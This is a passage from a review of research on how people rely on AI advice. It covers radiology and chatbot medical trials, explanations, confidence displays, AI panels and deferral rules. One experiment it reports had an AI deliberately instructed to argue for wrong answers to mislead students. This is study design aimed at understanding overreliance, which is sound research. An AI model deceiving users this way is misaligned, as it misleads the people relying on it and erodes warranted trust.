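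Jones and colleagues gave people much clearer evidence. In their third experiment, 420 students answered two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability. About half then discussed some of their answers with an AI, and the rest received bare hints. For the first four questions, the researchers instructed the AI to argue either for the right answer every time or for the wrong answer every time. The AI then argued against an answer that the student had got right. On average, students were 95% sure of that answer.

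| Students who discussed the questions | Persuaded after four right answers | Persuaded after four wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Told the correct answer each time | 67% | 21% |
| Not told | 38% | 48% |

Students who learned the correct answers became much harder to mislead. When students didn't learn the answers, the AI's record made no significant difference to how persuasive it was. In an earlier experiment without feedback, students rated an AI that was always wrong as making more errors than one that was always right, but the two AIs persuaded them about equally often on the final question.

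Students' trust in the AI also started high rather than building gradually. In the first experiment, where students got feedback, those who used an AI that was always wrong accepted its answer in 56% of disagreements on the first question they discussed and 35% on the fourth.

The difference between the physicians and the students suggests that seeing outcomes isn't enough. The students could tell after every question whether the AI had been right, whereas the physicians saw outcomes that depended partly on chance and their own treatment, which is closer to the feedback doctors usually get. The students' task was also artificial because the AI was deliberately deceiving them and they discussed only five questions.

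### Several AIs and the pressure to agree

Consulting three AIs gave better results than consulting one on two of the three tasks that Tsuchiya and Baba tested, but consulting five gave no further benefit. With three AIs instead of one, accuracy rose from about 71% to 74% on the income task and from about 64% to 68% on the dating task. The AIs were simple prediction programs that were each right on exactly 35 of 50 cases.

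Participants were much more likely to change their answer when all three AIs disagreed with them than when only two did:

| Task | Accepted right advice: unanimous / split | Accepted wrong advice: unanimous / split |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% / 46% | 79% / 40% |
| Recidivism | 54% / 31% | 58% / 25% |
| Dating | 59% / 37% | 68% / 35% |

Tsuchiya and Baba conclude that consensus encourages over-reliance. Participants didn't become better at spotting wrong advice, because unanimity led them to follow both right and wrong advice more often. But a unanimous panel is more likely to be right. If three AIs are each right 70% of the time and err independently, they are right 93% of the time when they agree on a two-choice question. Following them more often is then sensible, even though it means accepting more wrong answers. After disagreements, participants were slightly more accurate with unanimous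 panels than with split ones in all three tasks, though the difference was significant only for income.

A unanimous panel deserves more trust when its members are more independent. If the three AIs were copies of one program, their agreement would add nothing to a single opinion, and the chance that their answer was right would be 70% instead of 93%. The AIs in this experiment had learned from the same 500 cases, so the true chance was probably between the two.

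A different explanation is that people go along with a majority to avoid standing apart from it. Some participants described feeling this social pressure, but average ratings of it were only 1.1 to 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6. Tsuchiya and Baba also tested whether people who felt more pressure, or thought the AIs were more intelligent, switched more often. Three of the 18 correlations were significant, compared with about one expected by chance.

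Asking participants how likely they think the panel is to be right would help show why they follow it. Someone who yields to pressure may follow the panel despite giving a low probability, while someone who treats three copies as independent evidence will give a probability that is too high.

### Knowing when one's own answer is right

When a person disagrees with an AI, she has to judge whether her own answer is likely to be right. *Metacognitive sensitivity* is the degree to which she is more confident when she is right than when she is wrong. One measure is the probability that she was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A score of 50% means that her confidence is no better than chance at distinguishing her right answers from her wrong ones.

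In the example of the 100 knee scans, the radiologist and the AI are both right on 60, only she is right on 12, and only the AI is right on 20. Suppose she feels sure of her answer on 9 of the 12 and on 6 of the 20. If she keeps the answers she is sure of and switches to the AI's answer on the rest, she scores 60 + 9 + 14 = 83, three more than the AI. Her metacognitive sensitivity on these 32 disagreements is about 73%.

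A colleague makes the same first diagnoses and feels sure equally often, but her confidence is unrelated to whether she is right. Following the same rule, she would also change her diagnosis on 17 scans, but would score only about 76. Both radiologists have the same diagnostic skill and reliance level, so the seven-point difference comes entirely from metacognitive sensitivity.

Overconfidence is a separate problem and is easier to fix. If a radiologist reports 15 points too much confidence on every scan, her right answers still rank above her wrong ones as often as before. She can get the same score by requiring 15 points more confidence before she overrules the AI. Her colleague can't beat the AI with any threshold and can at best match its score of 80, by setting the threshold so high that she always follows the AI.

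People do use their confidence in this way. In the second experiment by Jones and colleagues, the odds that the AI would persuade a student fell by about a quarter for each extra 10 points of initial confidence. But confidence couldn't guide students well in that experiment, because the researchers had chosen equal numbers of confident right answers and confident wrong ones for the first four discussions.

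Advice can raise people's confidence without making them more accurate, so researchers need to record confidence before people see the advice. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, students' average confidence on the final question rose from 21% to 76% after they talked to the AI, while their accuracy went from 51% to 47%.

Recording people's confidence before they see the advice also helps to separate the causes of bad decisions. Someone who rejects right advice mainly when she is sure of a wrong answer has poor metacognitive sensitivity, at least in those cases. Someone who rejects it even when she is unsure probably distrusts the adviser. If she abandons right answers that she was sure of, she is probably giving the AI too much weight.

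## Choosing how the AI's advice is presented

A hospital that knows why its radiologists lose accuracy can try changing how it presents the AI's advice. It can add an explanation or a confidence figure, ask radiologists for their own answer before showing the advice, or withhold the advice on some scans. Many such changes make people follow the AI more or less often without helping them tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

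A display that helps people judge the AI's advice is useful however accurate the AI is. If a display makes people follow the AI more often, whether its advice is right or wrong, their decisions become more accurate only if the AI is right often enough.

### Explanations

Designers hoped that explanations would expose the AI's bad reasoning. In early experiments, people with explanations often scored higher, but the AI was usually far more accurate than they were, so anything that made them follow it would have raised their scores. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* therefore used cases on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Its 1,626 participants judged whether beer and book reviews were positive, or answered law-school admission questions. People who saw explanations did no better overall than people who saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. Explanations often raised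 accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out.

The researchers also tried an "adaptive" explanation, which gave reasons only for the AI's answer when the AI was confident and added reasons for the alternative when it was unsure. In a pilot, people had seemed less ready to accept wrong advice when they saw reasons for both answers, but the adaptive version did not significantly improve accuracy.

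Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, had 300 people predict either a person's income bracket or whether a defendant would reoffend. A third worked alone, a third saw an AI's prediction, and a third saw the prediction and a rule that explained it. The predictions made people more accurate about income but not about reoffending, and adding the rules did not significantly improve accuracy on either task. Only 14 of the 200 people with an AI were more accurate than it was, and 10 of those 14 had seen no explanation. The explanations did not help even though participants learned the right answer after every decision, a condition in which Berger and colleagues found explanations more promising.

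The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues likewise found no significant effect of explanations on complementarity.

### Whether people can check the answer

Fok and Weld argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation helps only to the extent that it lets people check the AI's answer easily. If an AI answers that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that gives his birthplace, the reader can confirm the answer in seconds. If it classifies a film review as positive and highlights the praise for the special effects, the reader learns what influenced the AI. But the highlight alone can't confirm the classification, because the reviewer may have gone on to call the film terrible.

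Someone who could check every answer perfectly would accept all the right ones and work out the rest alone. If *h* is the person's accuracy on the cases the AI gets wrong, the final accuracy is

*a* + (1 − *a*) × *h*

Fok and Weld give the example of an AI that sorts images into 1,000 categories and is right only 10% of the time. With its help, a person who is right 80% of the time alone would still improve to 82%. The formula gives the 92% ceiling described earlier for the knee radiologist.

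Fok and Weld also sorted 29 earlier results by whether the explanations let people check the AI's advice. Of the 24 whose explanations did not, 21 showed no complementarity, and in the other 3 people achieved it with or without explanations. All 5 results with checkable explanations showed complementarity. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld judged for themselves which explanations were checkable, after the results were published.

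*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tests this more directly in five studies with 731 people. Participants looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced how often people accepted the AI's wrong answers in harder mazes, but made little difference in easy ones. The reduction was larger when the explanation took less effort to follow. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when the researchers paid more for accuracy. These results support the idea that people accept wrong advice partly because checking it isn't worth the effort.

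It may also explain some of the earlier failures. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that checking an explanation was often about as much work as doing the task. For example, a person who has to add up the fat in an AI's list of ingredients saves little effort compared with judging the meal directly.

Mazes are unusually well suited to explanations, because anyone can follow a highlighted path to see whether it reaches the exit. A judge can't confirm today that a defendant will reoffend next year, whatever explanation the AI gives. Even in a maze, a path that reaches the exit proves that there is a way out, but a path that hits a wall doesn't prove that there is none.

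Diagnosis is an intermediate case. An AI that reports a torn ligament can outline the tear for the radiologist to re-examine, but one that reports an intact ligament has nothing similar to outline. This limitation may matter little for this radiologist, because five of the six right answers she lost compared with the best policy were on scans where the AI reported a tear and she didn't. Outlines would address those disagreements, though the hospital would still have to test whether they persuade her only when the tear is real.

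### The same support on two tasks

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found that the best kind of support depended on the task. In one experiment, 80 people each answered ten law-school admission questions with advice from ChatGPT-5. The researchers held the AI's accuracy at 60% and gave each group of 20 a different display:

| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Accuracy |
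|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and a probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and the language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Only the last group beat the AI. Compared with the group that saw answers alone, it gained 24 points. About 16 came from accepting more right answers and 8 from correcting more wrong ones, so the explanations seem to have done more than make people agree. Even so, this group failed to correct over half of the AI's mistakes. (The paper gives identical test statistics for accuracy and for corrected mistakes. One of them may be a copying error, so the second difference is less certain.)

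The result also depends on the AI's low accuracy. If people kept the same habits with a better AI, they would outscore it only if it answered less than about 81% of questions correctly. With an AI that was right on 90%, they would score 85%. Nobody answered the questions without AI, so the experiment doesn't show how much the advice improved on people's own answers.

The other task used visual puzzles in which people work out the missing panel of a pattern. Cohen and colleagues gave 100 people ten puzzles each, chosen so that the AI was right on six of them. People without AI support got 24.6% right. The four groups with AI support got between 53.5% and 60.5% right, with no significant differences among them. People who saw the language model's explanations corrected 16% of its mistakes, while people who saw a probability for each option corrected 37.5%. That difference may be due to chance,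 or to the explanations and probabilities coming from different AIs.

An earlier study with 27 people separated the effect of the AI's answer from the effect of an explanation. Participants got 37.0% of the puzzles right on their own, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. The explanation made them more confident but not more accurate.

The results may differ between the tasks because one kind of explanation is easier to check. A reader can go through a written argument about a logic question line by line, while a verbal description of a visual pattern is harder to compare with the picture. But Fok and Weld classed the written explanations in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* as uncheckable, and those were for the same kind of law-school question. Cohen and colleagues took their expert explanations from that experiment, and people did far worse with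 them than with ChatGPT-5's. The type of explanation evidently isn't enough to predict whether it will help, so a hospital has to test the actual text or image its doctors will see.

### Highlighting what the person doesn't know

Most explanations of a prediction cover everything that influenced it, including facts the person has already taken into account. Guo and colleagues instead highlighted the features through which the AI improved on people's judgment. To find these features, they collected people's unaided price estimates for the houses, then combined them with the AI's predictions and the actual sale prices. To do the same for scans, a hospital would need its doctors' unaided readings, the AI's predictions and the confirmed diagnoses.

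In the house-price experiment described earlier, they added these highlights to ordinary explanations, which showed how much each feature changed the predicted price, such as $13,300 less for having no fireplace. With the AI that had more to add, including the highlights reduced people's average error by about one percentage point more than ordinary explanations alone, which did no better than no explanation.

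This is one of the few displays meant to keep people from counting shared evidence twice, but the experiment did not measure whether it did. The researchers had also built in the AI's advantage, and people improved less when the highlights came with the AI that lacked it. Highlighting is therefore worth trying only after a pilot has shown that the AI adds something.

### Confidence and reasons for doubt

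A confidence figure changes from case to case, so it can give people a reason to follow the AI on one scan and question it on the next. This works only if the figure tends to be lower when the AI is wrong, and if people know what it means.

The evidence that showing the AI's confidence helps is mixed. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, it did as well as showing explanations. In the experiments by Cohen and colleagues, people who saw probabilities scored highest on the puzzles, though not significantly so, and lowest on the law-school questions.

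An AI can also express doubt in words. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes earlier research in which hedged wording made people less confident and less likely to accept the AI's answers, but no more accurate. It also reports that feedback about the AI's performance can influence people more than the AI's stated confidence does, even when that confidence is accurate.

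*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) tested whether explaining the AI's doubts would work better. In the study, 208 people checked eight claims, such as the claim that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. A language model judged each claim true or false and gave its certainty as a percentage. Participants could open two documents containing the evidence, then either used the AI's verdict or asked for more research. One group saw only the verdict and the percentage. A second group also read the reasons for the verdict, and a third read an explanation of which passages had made the model more or less certain.

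| | Percentage only | Reasons for the verdict | Reasons for the certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used right verdicts | 73% | 76% | 71% |
| Used wrong verdicts | 36% | 39% | 32% |
| Opened all the evidence | 83% | 57% | 55% |

Neither kind of explanation significantly changed how often people used the AI. People did respond to the percentage, using 62.6% of the verdicts with high certainty and 46.5% of those with low certainty. But the researchers had chosen the claims so that the AI was wrong equally often at both levels, so following the percentage couldn't improve anyone's decisions.

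The percentage was also hard to interpret. The verdict on the windmill claim was "False" with 31% certainty. With only two possible answers, a 31% chance that the claim is false would make "True" the better verdict. Warren and colleagues had calculated the figure from the spread of the model's output probabilities, which is not the chance that its verdict was right. Stating the probability that that particular verdict was correct, as Hullman and colleagues recommend, would have avoided the confusion.

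Participants still rejected most of the wrong verdicts, probably because they read the evidence documents. More people reported using these than any other source in every group except the one that read about the model's certainty, where about as many reported using the model's explanations. Everyone had access to the documents, so the experiment can't show how much the documents helped. Both kinds of explanation led people to open fewer documents, which saves time if the explanation is sound but otherwise removes a check on it.

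In the first pilot sessions, people judged the claims for themselves, and they often read the documents and ignored the AI. The researchers then changed the question and added a five-minute limit so that participants would pay attention to the AI. The original behaviour matters to buyers of AI support because it suggests that people with good evidence and enough time may not need a verdict from the AI.

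### Steps that make people think first

Another approach is to delay the advice, or to ask people for their own answer first. Researchers call this cognitive forcing. Vasconcelos and colleagues summarise a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos in which cognitive forcing made people accept wrong advice less often, but also made them accept right advice less often. Participants performed best with the versions they liked and trusted least, so a hospital that chose a version by user ratings could easily discard the one that worked best.

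The veterinary radiologists studied by Fogliato and colleagues showed a similar pattern on the clearest findings, where answering first lowered accuracy by 2 points when the AI was right and raised it by 4 when the AI was wrong. If these small differences are real, answering first improves overall accuracy only when the AI is wrong on more than a third of such findings. Answering first would probably worsen the results of the knee radiologist, who already rejects too much good advice.

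The steps also take time, so they are worth adding only if they lead to enough extra correct diagnoses, and the same is true of consulting the AI at all. The hospital could save time by asking its radiologists for a first answer only on the kinds of scan where they tend to accept wrong advice.

Fok and Weld include in this group an AI that gives evidence for and against several options without recommending one. People then have to weigh the evidence themselves, but they can't copy the answer of an AI that is more accurate than they are when they are in a hurry.

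### Advice split by source

An AI may combine several kinds of evidence, such as a scan and a blood test, into one answer. Showing what each source suggests might let a doctor notice when the sources conflict. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* tested this approach with 240 people who judged whether used cars were overpriced. GPT-5.1 assessed each car from its photographs, from its specifications and from both together. All participants saw the combined answer, and half also saw the two separate ones.

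The researchers chose the cars so that the combined answer was right 75% of the time whether or not the two sources agreed.

| | Combined answer only | Separate answers shown too |
|---|---|---|
| Sources agree: accepted right advice | 70.8% | 80.0% |
| Sources agree: overrode wrong advice | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| Sources conflict: accepted right advice | 68.8% | 69.4% |
| Sources conflict: overrode wrong advice | 46.2% | 46.7% |

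People trusted the AI more when they could see that the sources agreed, but seeing a conflict hardly changed anything. When the sources agreed, accuracy rose by 3.8 points because the AI was usually right. If people had changed their behaviour in the same way with an AI that was right less than about 58% of the time, the display would have reduced their accuracy. Across all the cars, accuracy rose by 2.2 points, which could have been due to chance. Even the group with separate answers and explanations reached only 66.9%, well below the AI's 75%.

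As with the panels of several AIs, relying on agreement isn't necessarily irrational. Nobody had told the participants that agreement was uninformative here, and they got no feedback that could have taught them this. But both assessments came from the same model, which could have made the same mistake twice.

The researchers suggest showing the separate answers only when they conflict, and telling people how reliable the AI is when that happens. A hospital could estimate that reliability from past cases. If the AI has been right on 85% of scans where its sources agreed and 60% where they conflicted, the display could warn the radiologist of a conflict and show the 60% figure. Nobody has yet tested whether this would lead people to override the AI less often when it is right and more often when it is wrong.

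### Showing advice only in some cases

The remaining options change who makes which decisions. They require the system to identify cases where the AI is likely to be wrong. Suppose the AI marks each of the 100 knee scans as "sure" or "unsure":

| AI's confidence | Scans | AI right | Radiologist right alone | Only AI right | Only radiologist right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | 60 | 56 | 44 | 14 | 2 |
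| Unsure | 40 | 24 | 28 | 6 | 10 |

The hospital could hide the advice on the 40 unsure scans, where the radiologist is more accurate than the AI. If she treats the rest of the advice as before, her expected score rises only from 78 to about 78.3, because she was already rejecting most of the AI's mistakes. A colleague who makes the same first diagnoses but follows the AI in 80% of all disagreements would improve from 78.4 to 81.6. Selective advice therefore mainly helps people who follow the AI too readily.

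In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, clinicians lost 10 points of accuracy on the cases where the AI was inaccurate. Withholding the advice in exactly those cases would prevent the whole loss, but a real system will also hide some good advice and show some bad advice. Clinicians may also come to treat missing advice as a sign that a case is difficult, or that nothing is wrong with the patient.

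### Narrowing the choices

When there are many possible answers, the AI can rule out the least likely ones and leave the person to choose among the rest. One way to set this up uses 100 past cases with known answers:

1. For each case, record the score that the AI gave to the right answer.
2. Find the fifth lowest of these scores.
3. On a new case, show every option with at least that score.

If the new cases resemble the old ones, the list will include the right answer at least 95% of the time. The person's accuracy is the chance that the list contains the right answer, multiplied by the chance that the person then picks it. Suppose a doctor picks the right diagnosis 60% of the time from ten options, and 75% of the time from a short list that contains it. With the short list, the doctor would be right in about 71% of cases (0.95 × 0.75).

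The list could also do harm if the doctor is right on most of the cases where the AI leaves out the correct diagnosis, because forbidding other answers would stop the doctor from correcting the AI. Narrowing the options also achieves nothing new for a yes-or-no decision, because a list with one answer hands the decision to the AI and a list with both gives no help. Guo and colleagues cite work by Straitouri and colleagues and by De Toni and colleagues that offers mathematical guarantees of better joint decisions. These guarantees depend on assumptions about how people choose, so a trial is still needed.

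### Assigning each case to the person or the AI

Instead of advising the radiologist, the AI could diagnose the 60 scans it is sure about and leave her the other 40. Together they would get 56 + 28 = 84 right, compared with 78 when she sees advice on every scan, and she would read 60 fewer scans. However, nobody would review the four scans the AI gets wrong among those 60, two of which she would have diagnosed correctly.

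Fok and Weld explain that someone who knows only that the AI is better overall will always choose the AI, and so can never beat it. Doing better requires information about individual cases. Experienced photographers, for example, do better with a camera's automatic exposure because they know it tends to fail on snowy landscapes and override it there.

A system can choose cases in a similar way. For each new case, it estimates the probability that the AI is right, *p*(AI), and the probability that the person is right, *p*(person). It gives the case to the person if

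*p*(person) − *p*(AI) > *c*

where *c* is the smallest gain in accuracy that justifies the person's time. If some mistakes are worse than others, the system should compare expected payoffs instead.

The simplest version uses a cut-off on the AI's confidence. Setting it well requires past cases with the AI's answers, its confidence and the true outcomes, and at least a rough idea of how accurate people are above and below the cut-off. A more precise version, known as learning to defer, also needs people's decisions on the same kinds of case, so that a program can learn which cases the AI handles well and which people do. The hospital should keep sending a few randomly chosen scans to both the AI and people. Otherwise it will have no recent human answers for the cases the AI handles, and can't tell whether the division of cases still makes sense.

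Cohen and colleagues calculated how accurate the answers to their visual puzzles would have been under a simple rule, which used the AI's answer when the gap between its two highest probabilities was large and otherwise kept the participant's. Accuracy would have been 69.5%, compared with 60.5% for the participants and 60% for the AI. The rule discarded a few of the participants' corrections of the AI's mistakes but restored far more correct AI answers that they had rejected. The researchers devised the rule after the experiment and applied it to answers that participants had given while seeing the AI's probabilities, so it still needs to be tested with new people.

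The experiments on dividing work described earlier had mixed results. One on classifying images showed a clear gain, but *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* found no consistent gain. A hospital also can't assign diagnoses to the AI where the law requires a doctor to make every one, though it can still use the same estimates to decide which scans deserve more of the doctor's time.

### Matching the option to the loss

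| Diagnosed loss | Option most likely to reduce it | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The AI adds little to what people know | None of these displays; use a different AI, or the better party alone | Moderate: follows from the possible gain, which a pilot can measure |
| People reject too much right advice | Explanations that make right answers quick to confirm | Weak to moderate: one small experiment on law-school questions; untested for outlines on knee scans |
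| People accept too much wrong advice, and the answer is checkable | Explanations that are much easier to check than the task is to do | Moderate: several maze studies, all with a simulated AI |
| People accept too much wrong advice, and the answer is hard to check | A first answer before the advice | Moderate for reducing acceptance; weak for overall accuracy, because people also reject more right advice |
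| Wrong advice misleads people on cases where the AI is unsure | Hide the advice on those cases | Weak: depends on how well the AI's confidence identifies its errors |
| People follow the AI on the wrong cases, and its confidence predicts its errors | Assign cases by confidence, where the law allows | Mixed: one clear success, one calculation after the fact and one set of inconsistent results |
| People count evidence they share with the AI twice | Highlight what the AI adds to their own judgment | Weak: one experiment, designed so that the AI had something to add |
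| People overlook conflicts between the AI's sources | Show the conflict with the AI's accuracy in such cases | Untested; showing the conflict alone had almost no effect |
| People choose badly among many options | Narrow the list | Mainly mathematical |

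## When the advice comes from a chatbot

The AI in the knee example reads every scan automatically. A chatbot, a language model that people consult by typing messages, has only the information its user provides. Accuracy can fall when the user decides what to mention, when the chatbot responds, sometimes with several possible answers, and when the user chooses among them.

The score of the AI alone also means something different for a chatbot. Researchers measure it by giving the chatbot a complete written case and a carefully worded question. A patient at home has to decide which symptoms to type in, so the score shows what the chatbot could contribute if its user asked well, not what would happen if people left the decision to it.

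### Members of the public

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 1,298 UK adults. Participants read everyday medical scenarios whose causes ranged from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. They chose the service they would need, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance, and listed the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right service for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

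Three groups each used a different language model: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3, and Cohere's Command R+, which searches the internet before answering. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and health websites. Each group gave 600 answers.

| Group | Model alone named a relevant condition | Model mentioned one in conversation | Relevant conditions per participant's answer (95% interval) |
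|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 0.42 to 0.54 |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 0.39 to 0.50 |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 0.34 to 0.43 |
| Control | – | – | 0.55 to 0.67 |

Chatbot users named at least one relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group, who used their usual sources, did better. Their odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, which is equivalent to at most about 48% of cases. Without a human user, GPT-4o chose the right service 64.7% of the time, Command R+ 55.5% and Llama 3 48.8%. Participants chose the right service 43.0% of the time overall, with no significant difference between chatbot users and the control group.

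The table makes it possible to separate the losses in naming conditions. Averaged over the three models, the share of cases with a relevant condition falls from 95% when the model has the whole scenario to 69% when a participant describes it. It then falls to at most 34.5% in participants' final answers. The second loss, at 34 points or more, is larger than the first. If we ignore people who found the answer without the chatbot's help, the final score is

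share of conversations that mention a relevant condition × share of those in which the user keeps it = 0.69 × 0.50 = 0.345

If participants had described their symptoms well enough to raise the first share to 95%, but still kept only half of the relevant conditions, they would have scored about 48%, roughly the same as the control group. If they had instead kept every relevant condition the chatbot mentioned, they would have scored 69% without describing their symptoms any better. These rough estimates suggest that helping people use the reply would raise scores more than teaching them to write better messages.

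Picking out the right condition was hard because the chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of these were relevant. Participants listed 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were relevant, so choosing at random from the chatbot's suggestions would have worked almost as well. Doctors may also find lists hard to use. In a radiology experiment, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, physicians who saw a list of possible diagnoses were not significantly more accurate than physicians without advice.

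### What the transcripts show

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out information needed to identify the condition. In 7 of those 16, the user mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the chatbot asked. Several people mainly asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the chatbot could suggest.

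The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, the chatbot started with a correct suggestion and added wrong ones after the user gave more details. Another reply recommended calling both an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number. Two people sent very similar descriptions of a bleed around the brain, and one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

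Some participants coped well. One seems to have withheld information on purpose, then used it to test the chatbot's suggestions. Others steered the conversation away from an error. Thirty transcripts are too few to show how often this happens.

Tests without real users would not have revealed the problem. Bean and colleagues scored the models on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions. In several scenarios, a model got more than 80% of the questions right while its users scored below 20%. The researchers also replaced the participants with GPT-4o playing a patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but they did well on different scenarios from real people. An organisation that plans to offer a chatbot to the public therefore needs to test it with real users.

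The participants read about an illness rather than having one, and a real patient might describe symptoms more fully or take more care over the answer. The control group could use the internet, so the trial is good evidence that these chatbots were no better than ordinary searching, but it doesn't show whether they were better than no help at all.

### Doctors with written cases

The first well-known trial with doctors found little benefit, although doctors should be better at knowing which facts matter and at judging a suggested diagnosis. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six cases based on real patients. All of them could use their usual resources, and half could also consult GPT-4 through ChatGPT. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone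 scored 92%. The estimated benefit was 2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −4 to 8.

These percentages are the scores graders gave to a written analysis, not rates of correct diagnosis. The analysis covered three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, the most likely diagnosis and the next steps. The correct final diagnosis earned two points, the same as a full account of the findings that supported one of the three candidates. A chatbot could therefore score well partly by writing thorough answers. On the final diagnosis, the physicians with GPT-4 had 1.9 times the odds of being at least partly right, though the interval ran from 0.9 to 4.0.

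The comparison also favoured GPT-4 alone because the researchers had refined their prompt over several rounds, whereas 14 of the 50 physicians had used a similar chatbot at most once. Poor prompts are therefore one possible reason for the gap. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, lists two others: physicians may have stuck to their first diagnosis, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it. It also notes that the trial tested none of these explanations.

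*From Tool to Teammate* tried to close the gap by instructing a custom version of GPT-4 to work through the case jointly with the physician. Physicians scored 85% and 82% with two versions of this arrangement and 75% with conventional resources, while the AI alone scored 90%. These figures come from *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, a 2026 paper on a trial with kidney cases. In that trial, clinicians included the right diagnosis among their top three 57.5% of the time with GPT-5's suggestions and 37.2% without them. GPT-5 alone did so 77.1% of the time.

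| Trial | Model | Without AI | With AI | AI alone | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% | 11% |
| *From Tool to Teammate* | Custom GPT-4 | 75% | 82% and 85% | 90% | 47% and 67% |
| Kidney cases | GPT-5 | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% | 51% |

Physicians gained least when they had an ordinary chatbot and had to work out how to use it. In the kidney trial, everyone in the AI group saw suggestions prepared in advance, so poor prompts couldn't affect the advice. But clinicians in the control group had no other resources to consult, which makes the AI look more useful than it did in the other two trials. The cases and scoring also differed, so the table can't show how much of the improvement came from the way physicians received the advice.

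*Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, a 2025 trial of treatment decisions, is a counterexample. In the trial, 92 physicians worked on five cases, and half of the physicians had GPT-4 through ChatGPT in addition to conventional resources. According to a 2026 review, *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, GPT-4 raised physicians' scores by 6.5 percentage points (interval 2.7 to 10.2). It also added about two minutes per case. The physicians with GPT-4 had to write their own questions too, yet they did about as well as GPT-4 alone.

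Chatbots may help more with treatment decisions than with diagnoses, but the two trials don't establish this. Their estimated benefits differ by 4.5 points, with a standard error of about 3.6 points, so the true benefit could be the same in both.

### The average benefit in diagnosis

Combining many trials gives a more precise estimate. *The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy* (Tretow, Feuerriegel and colleagues, 2025) pooled 15 studies with 498 physicians and found that language models improved diagnosis by a Hedges' g of 0.20. *AI helps doctors make slightly better diagnoses* (Yesil Science, 2026) reports an updated version with 42 studies published up to June 2026, which found an average of 0.22 (interval 0.18 to 0.27).

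This is a small effect, about a third of the 0.64 that Vaccaro and colleagues found for AI support in general. Goh and colleagues expected case scores in their trial to have a standard deviation of about 16 points, so a g of 0.22 would be a gain of roughly 3.6 points. They planned the trial to detect a gain of 8 points, so they would probably have missed the average benefit, and their result is compatible with a benefit of that size.

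Results differed widely between specialties and models, and most of the studies were preprints or simulations. The average also compares clinicians using AI only with clinicians working without it. The review *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that clinicians with AI did not consistently outperform the AI alone in studies that tested both.

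### Answers with citations

A chatbot can cite sources so users can check its answers. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, built a system called CORA that searches medical guidelines and a textbook, then has a language model answer from the passages it finds. Their main experiment used Meta's Llama-4 Scout as the language model.

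Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. For each question, they then saw CORA's answer, judged whether each cited passage supported it, and could change their own answer. They didn't have to write messages to CORA, so the experiment isolates the final step of deciding whether to accept the advice.

Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The published counts imply that CORA was right on 87.5% of the same questions, so there was augmentation but no complementarity. How physicians treated the advice depended strongly on what they thought of the citations:

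| Physician's judgement | Switched to CORA's right answer | Kept their own right answer when CORA was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At least one citation supports the answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| No citation supports it | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

When physicians thought a citation supported CORA's wrong answer, they gave up their own correct answer about two thirds of the time. Chanda and colleagues warn that a passage about the relevant disease or drug can make a wrong answer look well supported even if it contains no evidence for that answer.

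The table doesn't prove that the citations changed the physicians' minds, because the physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, and those who already found it convincing may have rated the passages more generously. Chanda and colleagues acknowledge that they did not assign supportive citations at random, and that the second column includes only 48 decisions. They also cite earlier research in which even randomly chosen citations raised people's stated trust in an answer, which makes it plausible that the citations had some effect here. A direct test would attach supporting, merely related or contradicting passages at random to both right and wrong answers, and leave some answers without any.

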